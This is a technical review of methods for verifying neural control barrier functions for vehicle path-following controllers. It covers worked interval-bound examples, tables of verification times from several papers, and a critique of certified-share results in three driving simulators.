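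| Slope in θ | −0.90 to −0.74 | −1.22 to −0.42 |
| d' | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| θ' | −0.47 to −0.35 | −0.71 to −0.11 |
| Calculated range of B' | 0.20 to 0.47 | −0.28 to 1.19 |
| True range of B' | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.54 |

The small cell passes, but the large one fails even though the Lie derivative is at least 0.19 everywhere in it. It fails because the calculation treats the two products in B' as independent. The first product is lowest in the corner where d = 0.508 and θ = 0.1, and the second is lowest in the opposite corner, where d = 0.308 and θ = −0.1. The calculation adds these two minimums, but no state is in both corners.

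A failed cell may thus contain a real violation or may only be too large. The usual way to find out is to split it. Dividing the large cell into four gives lower bounds of −0.07, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.13, so only the quarter with the smaller d and positive θ still fails. Dividing that quarter into four gives lower bounds of at least 0.05, so every cell now passes. This takes seven cells, while a uniform grid of the smallest size would take 16. For the whole ellipse, a uniform grid with half-width 0.02 has about 1,100 cells. The boundary crosses about 140 of them, and all of these pass.

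If the Lie derivative is negative somewhere on the boundary, some cell will fail the check at every size, so the program needs a minimum cell size at which it stops splitting. A cell shows a violation if its whole range is negative and the boundary crosses it. A cell that is still undecided at the minimum size may or may not contain a violation.

The required cell size depends on how far the Lie derivative is above zero. At the centre of this cell it is 0.33. If it were 0.01, the cells would have to be about 33 times narrower, because the error in the calculated range is proportional to the cell's half-width. If the derivative were that small along the whole boundary, the boundary would cross 33 times as many cells in two dimensions and more than a million times as many in five. A barrier function that barely satisfies its conditions can therefore be impossible to verify in practice, which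 is one reason to train with a margin.

The same calculation can cover curved roads. If the curvature κ is anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2 (bends in either direction with a radius of at least 5 m), the range of θ' over the small cell widens to [−0.69, −0.16]. The lower bound on B' falls from 0.20 to 0.07, but the cell still passes. This holds even if the curvature changes while the vehicle is in the cell, because the calculation includes every value of κ at every state.

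### An early proof for a neural path follower

The two equations of the worked example are almost the ones in a 2018 case study by researchers at Toyota and the University of Southern California. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, considered a car that drives at a constant speed V and turns at whatever rate the controller commands. On a straight path, their equations simplify to

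d' = V sin θ,  θ' = −u(d, θ)

where u is the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of tanh units. The number of hidden units varied from 10 to 1,000. Only the controller was a network. The barrier function was a quadratic, so its safe set was an ellipse, as in the worked example.

An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES trained the controller by direct policy search. It proposed sets of network weights, simulated the car with each on a path made of straight segments, and repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce a penalty on the steering command, both errors, and the car's final distance from the end of the path. For the 10-unit network, which has 41 weights and biases, the search ran for up to 50 rounds with 152 candidates in each.

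For the proof, they declared two regions in advance. The car starts with |d| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ π/16, about 11 degrees. The unsafe states are those with |d| above 5 or |θ| above a value just under 90 degrees. The paper gives no units for distance. The search for an ellipse between the two regions followed the older pattern of linear programming with a solver's counterexamples:

1. Simulate the car from random starting states.
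2. Choose the coefficients of a quadratic W that is positive and decreases along these simulated drives.
3. Ask a solver whether any state between the two regions has W falling more slowly than 0.000001 per unit of time, or rising.
4. If the solver finds such a state, simulate a drive from there, add the new constraints, and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, look for a level ℓ such that the ellipse W ≤ ℓ contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and ask the solver to confirm both facts.

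With the signs used here, the barrier function is ℓ − W. Step 3 is stricter than the barrier conditions because it requires W to decrease at every state between the regions, not only on one ellipse. In exchange, ℓ can be chosen at the end. If no quadratic satisfies the linear program, or the procedure reaches its limit on rounds, it ends without a conclusion.

The solver was dReal, which handles formulas with sines, exponentials and tanh. Like the cell check, dReal works with boxes of states and intervals. It discards boxes that cannot contain a solution, splits the others and repeats. A result of "no solution" proves that none exists. The other possible result means only that a solution exists if one allows a small numerical error δ.

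Tuncali and colleagues repeated the search 30 times for each controller, with different random simulations. The average results were:

| Hidden units | Rounds needed | Seconds per solver query | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 40 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 49 |
| 70 | 2.8 | 15.6 | 122 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 43 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 35 |
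| 300 | 1.7 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 153 |

They conclude that the method scales well with the size of the controller. The times don't grow explosively with the number of units, or even rise consistently, as the controller with 300 units took five times as long as the one with 1,000. Each row is a separately trained controller, and how finely dReal has to split its boxes depends on how close that controller comes to violating the condition. The state has only two components, which keeps the number of boxes manageable even when each one takes a long time to evaluate.

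The proof covers a single straight line, although the controller was trained on a path with corners. At a corner, the angle error jumps by the angle between the two segments, and the proof carries over to the next segment only if the car is still inside the ellipse after the jump. The model also leaves out tire slip, steering lag and any limit on the turning rate. Unusually, the paper states openly that the proof assumes the car's software uses the same functions and weights as the dReal queries. This assumption is needed because the simulations ran in MATLAB, which may compute tanh and the network weights slightly differently from dReal.

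### Barriers made of flat pieces

When the barrier function is a network too, its gradient appears in the Lie derivative, which makes the solver's task much harder. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put the practical limit for such solvers at networks with around 20 units in one or two hidden layers.

When B is a network of ReLU units, each unit is either on or off, so the state space divides into regions with flat sides, and B is linear in each region. Its slopes are constant within a region, so the check doesn't need bounds on them. The boundary B = 0 consists of flat pieces, one for each region it crosses, and a program can check them one by one.

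The difficulty is at the edges where two pieces meet, because B has no gradient there. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which ignoring the edges leads to a wrong result. Let B = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which four ReLU units can represent. Its safe set is a diamond. The system is

x₁' = x₁ + u,  x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂

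with no limit on the control u. Wherever B has a gradient, some u makes B increase. But at the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the state moves upwards at a rate of 5 whatever u is, and leaves the diamond. Just to the right of the corner, B increases only if u is below about −5, and just to the left only if u is above about 5. No control meets both demands at the corner.

Zhang and colleagues therefore derive a condition that is both necessary and sufficient at edges as well. At each boundary state, some allowed control must keep B from falling according to one of the adjoining linear pieces and, at the same time, keep the state from leaving the region where this piece applies. Their program first uses a grid and bounds on B to find the cells that the boundary crosses. It then lists the linear regions in these cells and all the combinations in which they meet, and solves an optimisation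 problem for each. Some of their results were:

| System | State components | Units per hidden layer | Linear regions | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 20 | 13 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 64 | 47 | 2 s | over 3 h |
| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | over 3 h |
| Darboux | 2 | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 185 s | over 6 h |
| Aircraft | 3 | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h | over 6 h |
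| Spacecraft | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h | not applicable |
| hi-ord₈ | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s | over 3 h |

Two of these systems are vehicles. The aircraft is a small drone that has to avoid a tree trunk, and the spacecraft has to stay within a certain distance of another spacecraft. The drone flies at constant speed and steers by turning, so it has the same equations of motion as Tuncali and colleagues' car, written in terms of its position in the plane and its heading. Darboux and hi-ord₈ are mathematical benchmarks. For the aircraft network with two layers of 64 units, listing the regions took nearly all of the 3.3 hours, and checking them took 18 seconds.

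A barrier with 32 units failed when dReal checked it together with the aircraft's standard steering rule. At the state dReal returned, B was 0.0033 and falling at a rate of 1.30. B would rise slightly if the aircraft flew straight instead, so the function passed Zhang and colleagues' check as a control barrier function, which requires only that some controller satisfy the condition. They count dReal's answer as a false negative. For someone who wants to certify the standard rule, the answer is useful and probably correct, because B is falling so fast next to the boundary that the γ inequality would hold there only with a γ of nearly 400.

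### Enumerating the pieces for a fixed controller

With a fixed controller, the corner problem largely disappears. The closed loop has one velocity at each state, and this velocity changes continuously, so two adjoining pieces can't require different controls at their common edge. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) turns this into a simple test. On each flat piece of the boundary, including its edges, the linear function for that region must not decrease as the state moves. The paper proves that the safe set is forward invariant if and only if all the pieces pass.

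The test allows a rate of zero, which, as in the earlier cubic example, is safe only if B is well behaved at its zero level. The theorem therefore assumes that B is zero only on the boundary of the safe set and positive inside. The test skips regions that touch the boundary only at a corner or lower-dimensional edge. If n regions meet at one state, the program checks at most n pieces, while the earlier method may have to check up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

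To find the pieces, the program starts with one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches the boundary. From the linear region there, it moves to each neighbouring region that the boundary also enters, and repeats this until it finds no new regions. This finds every piece if the boundary is connected, but if the boundary has separate parts, the program follows only the part on which it started.

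On each piece, the program then looks for the lowest rate of change of B. If it finds a negative value, it also gives a state on the boundary where B decreases, which proves that B is not a valid barrier. This is the falsification in the title. If it finds no negative value, the result is final for a linear system, because the search is a linear program. For a nonlinear system, the search may have missed the lowest point, so dReal has to confirm that no violation exists.

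Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on four benchmark systems with two to six state components, none of which the paper's main text presents as a vehicle. The program proved 17 networks valid and 7 invalid. Zhang and colleagues' method could verify five of the seven networks for the two-dimensional system, assuming its searches had found the true optimum. For all the others, it gave no answer or ran out of memory.

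The seven invalid networks show why a program should search for violations as well as proofs. A method that can only prove validity would have left them undecided, just as it would leave a valid function undecided if its bounds were too loose. An engineer would then not know whether to retrain the network or buy more computing time.

Six dimensions is close to the limit for this approach. Checking a network with one layer of 32 units took 4 seconds in two dimensions and 88 seconds in four. In six dimensions, checking a network with one layer of 20 units took five and a half hours, and checking one with two layers of 12 units took more than eight and a half hours.

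### Bounds that depend on the state

Qin and colleagues' barrier uses tanh, so it has no flat pieces to list, and a check has to rely on bounds. Wang and colleagues combine bounds with automatic splitting. They start with large boxes and calculate ranges for B, its slopes and the dynamics over each one. They accept a box if the γ inequality holds for the worst combination of these ranges, and otherwise split it, until the boxes reach a minimum size. Because they check the inequality at every permitted state, they don't need to find the boundary, but they have more boxes to process. They treat B, its slopes and the dynamics as independent, so their bounds give the same kind of false alarm as the large cell in the worked example, and they point out that a failed check does not disprove the barrier. They applied the method to an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional navigation task.

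Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, reduce these false alarms by bounding each quantity between two linear functions of the state instead of two numbers, which keeps track of how the quantity depends on the state. For a network, their method first encloses each unit's tanh curve between two straight lines over that unit's input range. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state that enclose B. The method bounds the slopes of B similarly, using lines around 1 − tanh², the derivative of tanh. For the vehicle's equations, it uses a linear approximation around the middle of the region plus a proven limit on the approximation's error.

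The Lie derivative contains products of slopes and rates, and the product of two linear functions is not linear. McCormick relaxation, a standard technique from optimisation, replaces it with a linear lower bound. If p is at least p_l and q is at least q_l, then (p − p_l)(q − q_l) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p_l q + q_l p − p_l q_l

The upper limits p_u and q_u give a second bound in the same way:

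pq ≥ p_u q + q_u p − p_u q_u

Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound. Networks with several hidden layers need this step for their slopes as well, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers.

For the cell in the worked example, with equal weights on the two bounds, the results compare as follows:

| Half-width | True lowest B' | Bound from ranges | Linear bound |
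|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.28 | −0.03 |

For the large cell, the linear bound is roughly 1.63d − 0.53. The terms in θ from the two products cancel, which cannot happen when each product is bounded only by a range. The cell still fails, but narrowly. Using only the second bound for the first product, and weights of 2/7 and 5/7 for the second product, raises the lower bound to 0.07, so the large cell passes without splitting.

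Reducing the half-width from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the linear bound's error about 25 times smaller, but the range calculation's error only about 5 times smaller. The example somewhat overstates the method's accuracy on networks because the slopes here are exactly linear. The lines enclosing a network's nonlinear slopes add further error.

Vertovec and colleagues use equal weights throughout and leave better choices for later work. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, because a linear function on a triangle is lowest at one of the corners, which makes it easy to check. If a triangle is undecided, the program splits it along its longest edge. The program can also swap the lower and upper bounds to prove that a region contains a violation. The method matches Ren and colleagues' in this respect, except that it may leave some regions undecided however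 long the program runs.

They tested it on six benchmarks with two to four state components, and verified all six networks completely. Four of the networks had two layers of 64 units, one had a third layer of 8 units, and the largest had layers of 128, 256 and 128. The largest took 145 seconds. The slowest was one of the networks with two layers of 64 units, which took 36 minutes and needed three million regions. dReal confirmed two of the six networks in 11 and 30 minutes, compared with 2 and 6 seconds for the new method. dReal ran out of time on two others, and the comparison has no dReal result for the last two. The new method's speed advantage probably comes partly from processing many regions at once on a graphics card, although the card was an old one with 6 GB of memory.

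One benchmark is a drone like the one in Zhang and colleagues' tests, with three state components and its steering rule written into the equations. Another is a cart that balances a pole. For the cart, the paper's conditions may not fully prove safety. They require B to be negative where the cart is too far along its track, but not at the test's limits on the cart's speed and the pole's angle. Unless B is also negative at those limits, the system can leave the region that the program checked without crossing B = 0.

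A learned vehicle controller would add a second network to this calculation. Vertovec and colleagues' method can handle this, because linear bounds can be propagated through a controller network in the same way as through B, but they did not test it on a learned controller. Tuncali and colleagues used a neural controller with a quadratic barrier. Among the complete proofs described so far, only the one by Zhao and co-authors covers a vehicle whose controller and barrier are both networks, and both networks were very small.

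## Checking the barrier against a black-box simulator

A black-box simulator returns the vehicle's next state but not the equations behind it. The bounds on B and its slopes still hold over a whole cell, because they come from the network's weights, but the range of the vehicle's motion now has to come from a finite number of simulator steps.

### Estimating the motion in a cell

Take a cell with centre s and half-width h, and let n be the number of state components that B receives. Qin and colleagues estimate the range of the closed loop's velocity f as follows:

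1. Start the simulator at s, let the controller drive for one time step Δt, and divide the change in the state by Δt. The result is an estimate of f(s).
2. Do the same from n displaced states, each a distance h away from s in one component.
3. Subtract f(s) from each displaced velocity and divide by h. This gives an estimate of the Jacobian J, the table of slopes of each velocity component in each state component.
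4. Extrapolate to the rest of the cell, so that velocity component j ranges over f_j(s) ± h Σ |J_ji|.
5. Widen this range slightly, because the velocity changes during the time step and is not exactly linear in the state.

Checking a barrier with two inputs takes three simulator steps per cell, with hidden components taken from records. To account for the time step, Qin and colleagues add LΔt, where L bounds the state's acceleration, and call this term negligible. They also assume that the second derivatives of f are negligible, but they give no value for either.

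### The constants a proof would need

Let A be the largest acceleration of any state component during the sampled steps, and M the largest second derivative of the velocity within the cell. Each velocity estimate is then wrong by at most AΔt/2. This error enters once through f(s) and twice through each of the n slopes. Curvature adds an error to the slopes and another to the extrapolation. In total, the range contains every velocity in the cell if it is widened on both sides by

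(n + ½)AΔt + ½n(n + 1)Mh²

For the cell of the worked example at d = 0.408 and θ = 0, with a half-width of 0.02 and a time step of 0.05 s, the sampled range without widening gives a lower bound of 0.22 on B', compared with 0.20 from the exact equations. The acceleration is at most 0.45 m/s² in d and 0.88 rad/s² in θ, so the formula widens the two ranges by about 0.06 m/s and 0.11 rad/s. This lowers the bound to −0.01, and the cell fails. With a time step of 0.01 s, the bound is 0.16 and the cell passes. Much of the widening is more than is needed, because neighbouring samples have nearly the same error and the errors mostly cancel in the slopes. Proving that they cancel would require another constant.

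The curvature term also has no valid M for any cell in which a unit of the ReLU controller switches on or off. The controller's slope jumps at the switch, so the closed loop has no second derivative there.

A Lipschitz constant avoids this. If K is the closed loop's Lipschitz constant, with differences measured by their largest component, one sample per cell is enough, and the range is f_j(s) ± (Kh + AΔt/2). Qin and colleagues assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz around each sample, but this only means that some K exists, and a proof needs its value. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests combining a constant for the controller with one for the vehicle. The controller's constant can be computed from its weights, but a black-box simulator doesn't supply the vehicle's.

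### A sharp change between two samples

Tires show how sampling can miss a violation. As the slip angle grows, the sideways force first rises in proportion to it and then levels off at the limit of grip. Suppose the sideways acceleration is 80 m/s² per radian of slip up to 0.1 radians and stays at 8 m/s² beyond that. For simplicity, let the slip angle be a state component.

A cell centred at 0.10 with a half-width of 0.02 has samples at 0.10 and 0.12. The simulator returns an acceleration of 8 m/s² at both, so the estimated slope is zero and the estimated range is a single value. But at 0.08, the cell's lower edge, the acceleration is only 6.4 m/s². If B' = 0.1a − 0.7 in this cell, where a is the acceleration in m/s², then B' is +0.10 at both samples and the cell passes, although B' is −0.06 at 0.08.

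The curvature term is not negligible even for real tires, whose curves have a rounded corner instead of a sharp one. If the slope falls steadily from 80 to zero over 0.01 radians, the second derivative is 8,000 and the term comes to 3.2 m/s². The Lipschitz constant of 80 gives 1.6 m/s², exactly the drop the samples missed with the sharp corner.

The dynamic model that Qin and colleagues used has linear tires, which never reach a limit of grip, so this error can't occur in it. TORCS simulates tire slip more realistically.

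Some methods estimate the missing constant from data. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* estimates Lipschitz constants for the barrier and the dynamics, then samples densely enough that if the condition holds at the samples, it also holds between them. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) also uses an estimated constant to set the margin for unseen states. Such estimates can be too low, because the largest ratio found among samples is only a lower bound on the true constant. In the tire example, the two samples give a ratio of zero.

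When Qin and colleagues call a cell certified, they make two claims of different strength. Their bounds on the gradient of B hold at every state in the cell, but their range for the vehicle's motion holds only if the closed loop is nearly linear across the cell and its velocity is nearly constant during the time step.

### When the simulator cannot start anywhere

The simulations of the kinematic and dynamic models can start from any state, but TORCS accepts only a small range of starting configurations, so the car has to drive to most states near the safety boundary. Qin and colleagues assume that they can collect enough transitions near that boundary. They report that the lack of resets made certification much harder, but they don't explain what they used instead of the displaced samples.

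Fitting the slopes to recorded transitions near the cell is a possible substitute, but records from one drive lie almost along a line, so the slopes across that line are unreliable. Suppose two records are 0.002 apart across the line and each velocity has an error of up to 0.005. The slope in that direction can then be wrong by 5, which shifts the estimated velocity at the edge of a cell with half-width 0.02 by 0.1. Records from several drives would help, but they are sparse near the boundary.

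Another option is to steer the vehicle to the boundary with other commands, hand over to the learned controller, and record the next step. The learned controller responds only to the current state, so this transition is as valid as any other. The transition still won't start exactly at the centre of a cell, and the hidden components may have values that the learned controller would never have produced.

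### A guarantee with a stated probability

A statistical claim is still possible without the constants. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider systems that move in discrete steps under random disturbances. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") claim has a small stated chance of being wrong and allows a small stated share of exceptions.

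Their method needs neither equations nor a Lipschitz constant. It assumes that the sampled states are independent draws from a fixed distribution, normally uniform over a safe set declared in advance, and that the disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution. The guarantee has three levels: with confidence 1 − β, at least a share 1 − α₁ of the safe states have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of staying in the safe set for one step. For a polynomial barrier with m coefficients, it takes

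N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂)) (ln(1/β) + m + 1)

sampled transitions. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and β at one in a million, a system with two state components needs 15,053. Wu and colleagues describe this number as independent of the number of state components. But the polynomials in these experiments have 2ⁿ coefficients, and a system with seven components needs 114,253 transitions.

The barrier B is a non-negative polynomial inside the safe set and −1 outside. A linear program chooses the polynomial's coefficients so that no sampled step takes B below a fixed fraction of its previous value. The polynomial is unnecessary for the safety claim, because the program succeeds exactly when all the sampled steps stay inside the safe set. If they do, the zero polynomial satisfies every constraint, and if any step leaves, no polynomial can. The standard bound for a series of trials without a failure gives the same guarantee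 from about 5,500 transitions.

Wu and colleagues also propose two methods that sample many disturbances from each state. The first again requires every sampled step to meet the barrier condition. For two components, it uses 3,764 states with 45 disturbances each, or about 169,000 simulator steps. The second constrains only the average change of the barrier, so it can tolerate occasional failures. It gives each state its own probability of staying safe, but uses up to 1,357 disturbances per state, or about 5 million steps for two components. Both methods must restart the simulator repeatedly from the same state, so they cannot be used with TORCS.

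In nine numerical examples with two to seven state components, the two methods that check every step certified five systems and failed on the other four. The averaging method gave a bound for all nine. Wu and colleagues then ran two tests in CARLA. In one, a conventional controller had to keep a car's speed between 20 and 60 km/h on a straight road. All three methods certified it, and the averaging method put the probability of staying in range for one step at about 98% for every speed. The speed also stayed in range in 1,000 simulated drives.

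The other test is closer to this report's subject because its controller was trained with reinforcement learning. A car had to follow another at a distance of 5 to 15 m, with a speed difference of at most 20 km/h. Both methods that check every step failed, even when Wu and colleagues relaxed the guarantee considerably. This is unsurprising because the declared set has the same defect as the lane strip. A car that is 5 m behind a slower one will be too close a moment later. The averaging method still gave an average one-step probability of at least about 84%.

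These figures apply to a single step. To keep the risk over a 200-step drive below 1%, the failure probability per step has to be about 0.00005. With α₁ still at 0.05, the formula then requires 15 million transitions, and the result covers only drives that stay among the good 95% of states. Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at every step, reasoning that the current state is probably a good one. But the 95% is a share of the state space by volume, and a controller that repeatedly returns the vehicle to the same small region may spend most of its time in the other 5%.

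The theorems also hold for other state distributions, so it may be possible to use the single-disturbance method with TORCS. One randomly chosen transition from each of 15,053 independent drives would give valid samples, whereas consecutive states from one drive are not independent. The 95% would then be a share of the states encountered while driving, which is closer to what matters on the road.

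### Proofs from the corners of boxes

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) obtains a full proof from simulator samples, again without a Lipschitz constant. The proof assumes that the system is monotone, meaning that if one state and its input are at least as large as another state and its input in every component, the same order holds between the states one step later. Freeway traffic is an example, since more cars on the road now never lead to fewer cars later. The proof also assumes that an unsafe state stays unsafe if any of its components increases, as with congestion.

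Under these assumptions, one simulator step from the top corner of a box, where every component is largest, gives an upper limit on where any state in the box can go. The barrier is a neural network whose weights are restricted so that its output never falls when an input rises. Here high values are unsafe, and the conditions in their simplest form are:

1. At the top corner of every box of starting states, B is at or below a threshold.
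2. At the bottom corner of every box of unsafe states, B is above the threshold.
3. If B is at or below the threshold at the bottom corner of a box, it is also at or below the threshold one step after the top corner.

The system is then safe for all time under every disturbance in the stated range. The training loss penalises violations at the corners, and a condition that holds at the corners also holds between them. Zero loss therefore proves that there are no violations, but training is not guaranteed to reach it.

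A more flexible version looks at K steps at a time. It requires that B stay at or below the threshold if it has been there for K steps in a row, which lets larger boxes pass. For n state components, the main experiments used n + 1 + 3K samples:

| System | State components | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 2 | 107 | 10 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
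| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 min |
| Ribosome flow (cell biology) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |
| Oscillators on a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 min |

A method based on Lipschitz constants needed a million samples for the population model with two components, and would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 components. The linear growth in the table holds only if the number of boxes stays constant as components are added. In a traffic example with only two components and K = 1, four boxes were too few, and the proof succeeded only after refinement increased the number to 103,000.

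Alavi and colleagues did not test vehicle steering, and steering doesn't obviously fit their assumptions. In the worked example, a larger d makes the vehicle turn further to the right, which lowers θ and breaks the order. A change of variables repairs this. With s = d + θ, the equations become

d' = sin(s − d),  s' = −s + sin θ − θ

For angles below 90 degrees, raising d never lowers s', and raising s never lowers d', so the system is monotone in d and s. The two edges of the lane then need separate certificates, because one edge is at high d and the other at low d. But with a less damped steering rule, such as θ' = −d − θ, the vehicle swings back and forth across the path, and no linear change of variables makes this motion monotone.

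For a learned controller, the order would have to hold at every state. A single pair of samples can disprove this, but proving it requires knowledge of the vehicle and the network, however many samples are taken. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise each component from those that lower it, but a black-box simulator of the vehicle doesn't provide this separation.

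### From the simulator to the car

All these guarantees concern the simulator's next state, and none of the experiments involved a real car. In real driving, the car's load, tire wear, steering delay and road surface differ from the simulator's.

If the difference between the simulator and the real car has a known limit, the check can widen the velocity range further to cover it. The worked example tolerated an error of up to 0.28 rad/s in the turning rate, so if the simulator follows the steering rule exactly, a car whose turning rate is within 0.28 rad/s of the simulator's is still safe. At 1 m/s with a wheelbase of 0.3 m, this allows the steering to be misaligned by up to about 3.9 degrees. A steering delay is covered only if its effect on the turning rate stays within the same limit. Sideways slip also changes d', so it needs its own limit.

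Engineers have to estimate the limit itself from measurements of the car. They can compare its motion with the simulator's predictions over many drives, but the largest difference they find is again only a lower bound, and the difference may be larger on a wet road. Applying the PAC method directly to the car would require measuring thousands of independent transitions, some close to the edge of the safe set, and a car can't be reset to a chosen speed and yaw rate. A PAC result from CARLA carries over to the car only if the car's next states have the same distribution as the simulator's, and engineers can't test this with samples from CARLA.

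## Measured results and what the certified share means

Qin and colleagues did not certify the whole boundary in any of their three simulations, so they used a weaker definition of a barrier function.

### The definition of an almost-barrier

Write Z for the safety boundary and S for surface area. If the barrier has only two inputs, Z is a curve and S is its length. For a number ε from 0 up to but not including 1, B is an ε-barrier function, or almost-barrier, if it is non-negative on all safe states, negative on all unsafe ones, and some region C of the state space satisfies

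S(C ∩ Z) / S(Z) ≤ ε  and  L_f B(x) > 0 for every x in Z outside C

The certified share is 1 − ε. The definition relaxes only the condition on the motion. C must include every boundary state where that condition fails, but it may also include states where the condition holds. In practice, C consists of the cells that did not pass the check.

Qin and colleagues concede that an almost-barrier no longer implies safety in the usual sense, because the vehicle may leave the safe set through C. They defend the almost-barrier because the strict definition is pass/fail, with the same result whether one cell fails or half of them do. An almost-barrier also shows where the weak regions are. An engineer can then keep the vehicle away from those states, and a monitor can call a human driver before the vehicle reaches them.

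### Three experiments

| | Kinematic model | Dynamic model | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tires slip sideways | no | yes | yes |
| Target speed | 30 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Barrier inputs | d, θ, speed | d, θ | d, θ |
| Safe and unsafe samples | 10,000 of each | 20,000 of each | 20,000 of each |
| Grid cells | 742,500 | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| Retraining rounds | 50 | 440 | 587 |
| Average time per round | 61.5 s | 51.2 s | 45.1 s |
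| Certified share | 99.05% | 86.4% | 91.14% |

The rounds took about 51 minutes in total for the kinematic model, 6.3 hours for the dynamic model and 7.3 hours for TORCS. Qin and colleagues used different tracks for training and evaluation, and there were no obstacles or other vehicles.

The best score comes from the least realistic simulation. Qin and colleagues describe the kinematic model as usable only at low speed, yet they ran it at 30 m/s. The paper's code repository sets the vehicle's wheelbase to 2.9 m. At 30 m/s, a steering angle of just 1.5 degrees therefore requires a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², about as much as ordinary tires can supply. At 10 degrees, the model vehicle corners at 55 m/s², where a real car would slide off the road. This inaccuracy matters most near the safety boundary, where the vehicle has to recover from large errors and is likely to steer hardest.

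The dynamic model does include slip, and its parameters show how much the barrier leaves out. The vehicle has a mass of 1,600 kg, a yaw inertia of 7,500 kg m², axles 2.175 m from the centre of gravity and a tire stiffness of 20,000 N/rad at each axle. With these values, at 10 m/s and small steering angles, the yaw rate lags the steering by about 0.4 s, during which the vehicle travels 4 m. The hidden yaw rate can therefore differ considerably from the one the current steering command would eventually produce.

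The three shares can't be used to rank the controllers or the simulators, because the speeds differ, the dynamic model's wheelbase is 1.5 times as long as the kinematic model's, and one barrier has three inputs while the others have two. A surface through a grid of 742,500 cells crosses roughly 10,000 of them, so even an uncertified share of 0.95% may be about 100 cells. Qin and colleagues report only one barrier for each simulation, so it's unclear how much the shares would vary if they repeated the training.

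Retraining made a large difference for the dynamic model. With the same controller throughout, the uncertified share fell from more than 50% to 13.6%.

### The comparison with Stanley and model-predictive control

For the kinematic and dynamic models, Qin and colleagues drew random starting states inside the learned safe set and simulated several time steps under the neural controller, the Stanley controller and model-predictive control. They then counted the trajectories that left the set. The neural controller had the lowest exit rate, and in the trajectories they plotted, it was the only one that always kept the vehicle inside the set.

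This is a reasonable test of the barrier, because frequent exits under the neural controller would have shown that the function was wrong. But it is weak evidence about which controller is safest, because the set was fitted to the neural controller's drives.

The vehicle from the worked example shows how easily such a comparison can be reversed. Its original rule, θ' = −d − 2θ, has the barrier function 0.5 − (3d² + 2dθ + θ²). A gentler rule, θ' = −d/4 − θ, has a barrier function of its own:

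B = 2.74 − (11d² + 2dθ + 40θ²)

Both sets lie within 0.5 m of the path, and each rule keeps the vehicle in its own set but can take it out of the other's. From d = 0.28 and θ = 0.30, inside the original rule's set, the gentler rule lets the vehicle swing out to 0.44 m and leave that set. From d = 0.49 and θ = 0, inside the gentler rule's set, the original rule turns the vehicle back towards the path so sharply that it leaves that set within half a second. Whichever rule supplies the barrier function therefore looks safer, even though the vehicle stays within 0.5 m of the path in both cases.

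A fair comparison needs a measure that doesn't depend on either controller. In a simulation of AutoRally, a 1/5-scale racing car, *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) counts collisions, in which the car touches the edge of the track, and crashes, in which it goes completely over the edge. With a target speed of 15 m/s, two sampling-based predictive controllers often left the track, while one that used a neural control barrier function stayed on it. It did better at other speeds too, without driving much more slowly. Each setting had only 20 trials, so even no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

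In the PPO experiment described earlier, Qin and colleagues started some training drives on the safety boundary, but they did not test starting from randomly chosen states with large errors, which might have helped as much. They also measured reward rather than how often the new controller left the path.

### Uncertified cells

The certified share depends on the grid, because a cell can fail merely by being too large. In the worked example, cells of half-width 0.02 certified the whole boundary. With cells of half-width 0.1, centred on multiples of 0.2, the boundary crosses 24 cells and only 4 pass. The certified share, counted in cells, falls to 17% even though the barrier and vehicle are the same.

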